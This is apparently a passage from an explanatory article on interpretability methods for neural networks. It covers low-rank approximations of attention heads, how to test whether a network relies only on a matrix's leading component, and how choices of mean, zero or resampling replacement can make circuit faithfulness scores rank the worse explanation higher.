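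We would expect three dimensions from four labels, because the four average keys sum to zero once their common mean is subtracted, and so span at most three dimensions. In the head that Lieberum and colleagues plotted, the keys formed four clusters arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron. The result shows that differences within each cluster hardly matter for these questions, but it is weak evidence that the head uses only three dimensions in general.

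A single direction would not have been enough, because it can only rank the four labels in one fixed order or its reverse. Two labels could therefore never get the most attention, however well the approximation reproduced the variance.

Lieberum and colleagues then changed the prompts without fitting new directions. Removing the introductory sentence or changing the punctuation between the answers made no significant difference. When the answers were labelled with random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, the low-rank version did significantly worse than the full one and recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions, but their components along those directions were smaller. The three directions therefore seem to represent partly an answer's place in the list and partly the familiar letters.

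Labels from 1 to 4 were not a useful test of the approximation because the unmodified model did poorly with them and these heads apparently contributed nothing to its answers.

### A weak feature can be essential

Fitting the directions to more varied data might close some of these gaps, but it would not help if the network represents an important feature too weakly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) demonstrated this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, using a small network with 32 binary inputs and two tasks. The easy task was to report the value of one input, and the hard task was to report whether the sum of four others was odd. The network did both perfectly on new inputs.

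The easy feature nevertheless accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two principal components (the directions of greatest variance), the network still did the easy task perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard task was at chance. Accuracy on the hard task rose above chance only when they kept at least four components. Dropping the strongest components instead harmed the easy task more than the hard one.

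Restricting the hidden layer to a few directions P is also a low-rank approximation of the weights, because it replaces the output matrix W with WPPᵀ, apart from a constant. Variance is a poor guide to which directions to keep. Suppose the hidden vector is (10a, b), where a and b are each 1 or −1, and the output matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 10. Both outputs are equally strong, but the first direction has 99% of the variance, and keeping only that direction removes b from the output.

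The hard feature was weaker partly because the network learned it later. Training on the hard task first narrowed the difference but did not remove it. Adam, a common optimiser, slightly reversed the bias towards easy features when combined with moderate dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this bias may explain the results with brackets. If the harder cases depend on more complex features, and the network represents those features with less variance, a projection will tend to drop them.

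### How to test a rank-one claim

The claim that a network uses only the leading component of a matrix combines several claims, which different experiments can refute. Each experiment should compare the changed network's outputs with the original network's on individual inputs, not just compare their average accuracy.

The most direct test is to replace the matrix with its leading component and run the network. If the outputs change, the dropped components matter for those inputs. If the outputs stay the same, the leading component may be sufficient, or the matrix may be irrelevant to the task. Removing the whole matrix distinguishes these two cases.

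The next step is to subtract the leading component and keep only the remainder. If the network still works, the leading component is not necessary, even if it was sufficient in the previous test. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a pair of scores that suits this comparison. Let m be a measure of performance. The score of a part of the network is

(m with only that part − m with nothing) / (m of the original − m with nothing)

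Ideally, the proposed part scores 1 and the remainder scores 0. Suppose accuracy is 90% with the full matrix, 30% without it, 84% with the leading component alone and 60% with the remainder alone. The leading component scores 0.9, but the remainder scores 0.5. An interpreter who tested only the leading component would miss that the remainder alone recovers half of the accuracy the full matrix adds.

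A random control tests whether the particular directions matter. One version replaces the leading component with a random rank-one matrix of the same norm. If the network works equally well with the random matrix, its performance with the leading component is not evidence for the interpretation. To judge the damage from deleting the leading component, one can compare it with the damage from adding a random rank-one matrix of the same norm to the full matrix, since both changes are the same size.

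Comparing a component with a random one of equal norm can still be unfair. If the inputs point mostly along v1 in a 768-dimensional space, a random input direction typically captures only about 4% of their length, so the random component has far less effect on the output. A stricter control also matches the size of the output change on real data. One can also check other behaviours, since a component whose deletion damages every task may be important without doing the specific job proposed for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise treats necessity, sufficiency and specificity as separate requirements.

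Replacing several matrices at once tests whether they compensate for one another. If two heads do the same job, truncating either may be harmless while truncating both destroys the behaviour. Small errors can also add up. If each of 48 truncations independently changed 1% of the answers, only about 62% of the answers would remain unchanged. Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time and warn that simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger gaps. If a joint test fails, one has to restore the matrices individually or in groups to find which need more components.

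Finally, one should repeat the tests on a different kind of input without changing the approximation. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends changes that preserve the proposed mechanism but break other cues that could produce the same answers. For example, if a head is thought to find the second item in a list, its approximation should still work with unfamiliar labels. The interpretation should also predict where the original network will fail.

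If the approximation fails on the new inputs, fitting new directions to them at the same rank can help explain why. If the refitted approximation works, that would mean the head needs only a few directions for each kind of input, but the directions differ between kinds. If it still fails, the rank may be too low, or the method of choosing directions may miss something important. Ordinary truncation of the weights doesn't use data, so it can't be refitted to the new inputs for this comparison.

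### What should replace the dropped part?

Dropping components from a matrix sets their contribution to zero, which removes both their average output and the way their output varies with the input. Replacing the components with their average output removes only the variation.

Suppose the dropped components add between 4.9 and 5.1 to a neuron's input, with an average of 5. Setting them to zero might switch the neuron off and make the network fail, while replacing their contribution with 5 changes the neuron's input by at most 0.1. If only the second version works, the network uses more than the leading component, but that component may still account for nearly all the important differences between inputs.

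The two kinds of replacement therefore test different claims. Friedman and colleagues projected the queries and keys themselves, which sets their components in the dropped directions to zero. Lieberum and colleagues subtracted the averages before projecting and kept them, so their success supports a claim only about the differences among queries and among keys.

Mean replacement also depends on the dataset used to compute the mean. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out that it preserves whatever is constant across that dataset. If every prompt asks for a name, the mean may still encode that a name should come next. Recomputing the mean on new inputs gives the approximation information it did not have before, so a test of the original approximation has to keep the old mean.

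A third option, resampling, replaces the dropped part's output with its output on another prompt. This avoids inserting an average that the network never produces, such as 0 for a component that always outputs 1 or −1. But the inserted value can carry a wrong answer, so a failure may result from misleading information as well as missing information.

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. Their own experiments showed that seemingly minor changes in method can strongly affect a faithfulness score. A score of 90% therefore means little unless readers know what replaced the missing part, at which positions, and how the researchers measured performance.

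### Can a faithfulness score prefer the worse explanation?

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better of two explanations gets the better faithfulness score. Each explanation was a circuit, a selection of a network's components or the connections between them. They made pairs of circuits of the same size by altering circuits that earlier researchers had identified in language models.

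Each circuit received a faithfulness score based on the KL divergence between its predictions and the full model's. A separate test measured how often the circuit gave the same answers as the full model on new prompts (or, in the year task, valid answers). The table compares pairs of circuits and shows how often the one with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts, broken down by what replaced the signals outside the circuit.

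| Task | Another prompt's values | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Later year than a given one | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Letters of an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

With zero replacement, the circuit with the better score did worse on the new prompts in more than half of the pairs for the year task. In those pairs, it was worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points. But zero replacement is not always the least reliable method, since mean replacement did worse on the indirect-object task.

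The test on new prompts replaced the missing signals with values from other prompts (resampling). The mean and zero columns therefore partly measure how far those methods differ from resampling, which is not necessarily the right standard. In the resampling column, both measurements used the same kind of replacement, so the errors must come from the difference between comparing probabilities and comparing answers, or from the choice of prompts.

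In pairs of circuits found by four automatic methods, the worse circuit received the better score 13.2% to 24.4% of the time, even with resampling. Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the altered inputs that the remaining components receive. Restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 wrong rankings. They had chosen both the cases and the signals, so this rate is not an estimate for all errors.

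Truncating one matrix changes much less of the network than replacing everything outside a small circuit, so these error rates do not apply directly to truncation. The same problem can still arise, especially when one truncates many matrices together. An approximation may then score well because it produces good results on the altered inputs, even if another approximation is closer to the original computation.
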